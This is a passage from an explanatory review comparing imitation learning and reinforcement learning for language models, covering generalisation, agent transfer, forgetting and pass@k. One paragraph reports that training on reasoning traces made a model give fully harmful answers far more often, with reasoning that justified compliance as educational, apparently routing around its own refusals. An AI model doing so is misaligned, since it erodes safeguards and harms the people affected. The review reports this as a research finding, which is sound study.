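| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 68.9 |

Anyone who tested the model after 20 steps would have concluded that imitation made it worse at everything. This seems to be because the model copied the wordiness of the solutions before it learned to use the checking and backtracking in them. On the programming test, its average answer grew from 765 tokens to about 22,000 by step 40, then shrank to 12,500.

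Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, the model scored 59.9% on the science test after eight passes through 2,500 examples, but 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. However, 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) made the model worse at almost everything, including mathematics.

The content of the demonstrations made an even larger difference:

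| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| The same problems with human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Number puzzles with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The number puzzles closely resemble Chu and colleagues' card game, because both require the model to combine given numbers to reach a target. Yet learning to copy solutions to the puzzles made the model better at programming. The solutions showed a lot of trial and error, which is useful well beyond arithmetic.

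A weak model doesn't benefit in the same way. After the same mathematics training, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 14.3% to 9.4% on the science test and from 9.1% to 7.0% on programming, but rose from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. In one answer, the model repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of space.

Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. The model trained by imitation scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 66.0% to 19.7% on AIME and 63.3% to 51.2% in science. But it learned from a stronger model's solutions, while the GRPO model learned only from its own attempts, and the total computation differed. The result is therefore better evidence that a good demonstrator helps than that imitation is a better training method.

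The training that produced these gains also made the model less safe. Before training, the model gave fully harmful answers to 20.0% of a set of harmful requests. This rose to 53.7% after training on solutions with full reasoning, but only to 23.3% after training on solutions without the reasoning. The retrained model's reasoning often justified helping, for instance by concluding that the answer was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way round any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse.

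### Giving imitation as many examples

Comparisons of the two methods typically give reinforcement learning far more text to train on. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, made eight attempts at each mathematics problem, whereas the imitating model saw one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways, and reinforcement learning raised its average score on 12 tests of general reasoning outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

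Imitation did worse than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, when models were trained on one correct solution per problem. Hou and colleagues then used as many correct solutions as GRPO had produced, about 39,000, and imitation nearly caught up. It matched GRPO when they also added about 98,000 wrong solutions to equal GRPO's total number of attempts. The wrong solutions may have helped because many of their steps were right. The larger datasets also included more of the rarer ways of solving a problem, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the general tests.

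Solutions from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning worked better than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and imitation on it beat reinforcement learning. This result favours imitation, but most of those demonstrations existed only because somebody had already run reinforcement learning, so a team using this recipe would still need to build a reward.

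Some of the measured gap may also come from formatting. The model trained only on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the form the grader expected.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the generalisation gap as a data problem, and tries to close it by filtering the demonstrations used to train models that read images.

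### Agents in unfamiliar environments

These results all come from puzzles, mathematics and short navigation tasks. For agents, a change of environment can also mean new tools, commands and result formats. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in five environments: WebShop, SearchQA, ALFWorld, a crafting game called TextCraft and a grid world called BabyAI.

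The training carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. The 7-billion-parameter model practised only on easy WebShop tasks, yet its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Gains in other environments were much smaller.

| Trained in | Gain there, 7B model (points) | Average gain elsewhere, 7B model | Average gain elsewhere, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +6.3 |
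| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +1.4 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points on the tasks it trained on and 3.4 on other tasks. Transfer was best between similar tasks. For example, training on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for a few key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box.

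The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the allowed actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. However, the smaller model's score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so this can't be the full explanation. Training on SearchQA also lowered the larger model's ALFWorld score from 26.6 to 16.8.

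A refund agent trained by reward in one shop's software might therefore handle harder refunds there but struggle in another shop's software. Training in several environments helped more. An agent trained on one environment after another ended up about as good as one trained on all of them together.

Xi and colleagues did not train an agent by imitation for comparison, so their results show how far reward training transfers but not whether it transfers further than cloning. Early experience, which uses no reward, also improved agents on some unfamiliar tasks. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field and concludes that supervised fine-tuning may generalise less well than reinforcement learning. But the agent projects it describes increasingly combine the two methods, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

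### What each method makes the model forget

There is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage to old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning with many different settings. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and older abilities such as programming and general knowledge. The older abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuned models lost more of them as they improved at the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics.

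*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, also caused more forgetting than GRPO.

The proposed reason is that learning from one's own attempts changes the policy less than imitation does. Suppose the refund agent should refuse a certain claim, and its usual wording for a refusal differs from the clerk's. In the table, the agent refuses 96% of the time after either kind of training.

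| Response | Before training (%) | After rewards (%) | After copying the clerk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse in the agent's usual words | 30 | 72 | 1 |
| Refuse in the clerk's words | 10 | 24 | 95 |
| Approve | 60 | 4 | 4 |

Both wordings earn the same reward, so in this example both become more likely by the same factor. Copying also replaces the agent's wording with the clerk's. The KL divergence between the original policy and the new one, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is 1.27 after training with rewards and 2.42 after copying, although the agent's decisions are equally good either way.

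Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They tested this on a small network that had to respond to a picture of an even digit with any even digit, and to a picture of an odd digit with any odd digit. A curve based on the distance explained 96% of the variation in the network's forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%.

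They also worked out which correct labels for the digits would change the small network least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the protection comes from staying close to what the learner would do anyway, rather than from the reward itself, and imitation can provide it too if the demonstrations are chosen that way. A clerk could reduce forgetting somewhat by editing the agent's own drafts instead of writing fresh replies.

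Chen and colleagues tried to isolate which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most of their tests. Training on the model's own recent answers mattered more, but those answers didn't have to come from the model's latest version. Fine-tuning on answers the model generated at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting.

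### Doubts about the explanation

The 2026 results are more mixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also measured forgetting in its distillation experiments and found no consistent benefit from using the learner's own text. At the same learning rate, the off-policy version forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. Lowering the learning rate removed most of the forgetting, with little loss on the new task. Chen and colleagues had found that a low learning rate protected old abilities, but fine-tuning then fell short of its best results on the new task, even with more passes over the data. The two projects used different training signals, so they may both be right. Because the learning rate affected forgetting in both, a comparison that uses only one learning rate is weak evidence.

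Theory supports part of the explanation. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) limits how far the average score on an old task can change, for scores between 0 and 1:

$$|\text{change in score}|\le \mathbb{E}_x\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

If the divergence is 0.005 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. But this divergence is measured on prompts from the old task, as in a similar bound in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026). A refund agent could stay very close to its old behaviour on refunds and still change a lot when someone asks for a poem. The finding in *RL's Razor* concerns the new task and is based on experiments. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies self-distillation, takes this finding as an assumption.

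*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) suggests that how far a model moves from the original may not reliably predict how much it forgets. Models trained with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and favour those that score well, forgot more the further they moved. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the distance had no clear relation to the score on old tasks.

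For agents, the evidence so far is encouraging. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop agent on TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it did slightly better at TextCraft than an agent trained on TextCraft alone. When they trained an agent on five environments in sequence, they saw more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

### How fair the comparisons are

None of these studies varies only the training method, because the choice of method usually changes who writes the training text.

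| Study | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting model, computation | Source of the answers |
| Ren and colleagues, against GRPO | Starting model, problems, number of updates | Total computation; a stronger model wrote the solutions to copy |
| Hou and colleagues, largest datasets | Starting model, problems, number of solutions, cost of the weight updates | Source of the solutions, most of which came from a model already trained by reward |
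| Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal | Starting model, prompts | Source of the answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Starting model, tasks, passes through the data | Source of the answers, apart from the fine-tuning on the model's own |

Hou and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods on equal terms, and the advantage of reinforcement learning disappears in their results. But they studied mathematics, and no study in the table made such a comparison on a long task with tools. The DAgger experiment on software problems included both methods, but not with equal data.

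### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

A model can improve its score by learning something new or by doing more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose half of a shop's difficult claims involve a missing receipt and half involve an unwanted gift. Before reinforcement learning, the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts at missing-receipt claims and 5% of its attempts at unwanted-gift claims. Afterwards, those rates are 90% and 0%.

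| Attempts per claim | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 45.0 |
| 8 | 58.4 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 98.1 | 50.0 |

The trained agent does far better than the untrained one when each gets a single try. Given enough tries, the untrained agent solves more kinds of claim, because training has made the trained agent concentrate on what already worked.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Verma's smaller experiment showed the same pattern. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that this training mostly made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. This conclusion parallels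 the claim that a few demonstrations bring out existing skill.

One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. An agent that decides refunds by tossing a coin has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if another model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. This problem matters less for programming, where it is hard to pass a good set of tests by luck.

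Another reply is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. The starting model had already learned by copying a stronger one, so the result doesn't show what training on rewards alone could achieve.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new skill. Suppose a claim needs two unusual steps, and the agent takes each with a probability of 1%. It takes both in one attempt out of 10,000, so even 256 attempts have only about a 2.5% chance of including a success, and a tester would probably conclude that the agent couldn't solve the claim. If the agent can practise the steps separately on easier claims until it takes each one half the time, it will solve the original claim in a quarter of its attempts.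 It could already take both steps at the start, but it now often solves a claim that it almost never solved before. Yue and colleagues' finding doesn't rule this out, and it may be how longer training on varied tasks works.

Imitation has a clearer way to add a skill than reinforcement learning does, because the demonstrator can supply steps that the learner would never try. Yue and colleagues found that copying a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Ren and colleagues' method beat GRPO by a large margin on AIME, which fits this finding, although they didn't measure success over many attempts. ReLIFT, a method from Jiang and colleagues, therefore trains the model by reward on most questions and switches to demonstrations for the hardest ones.
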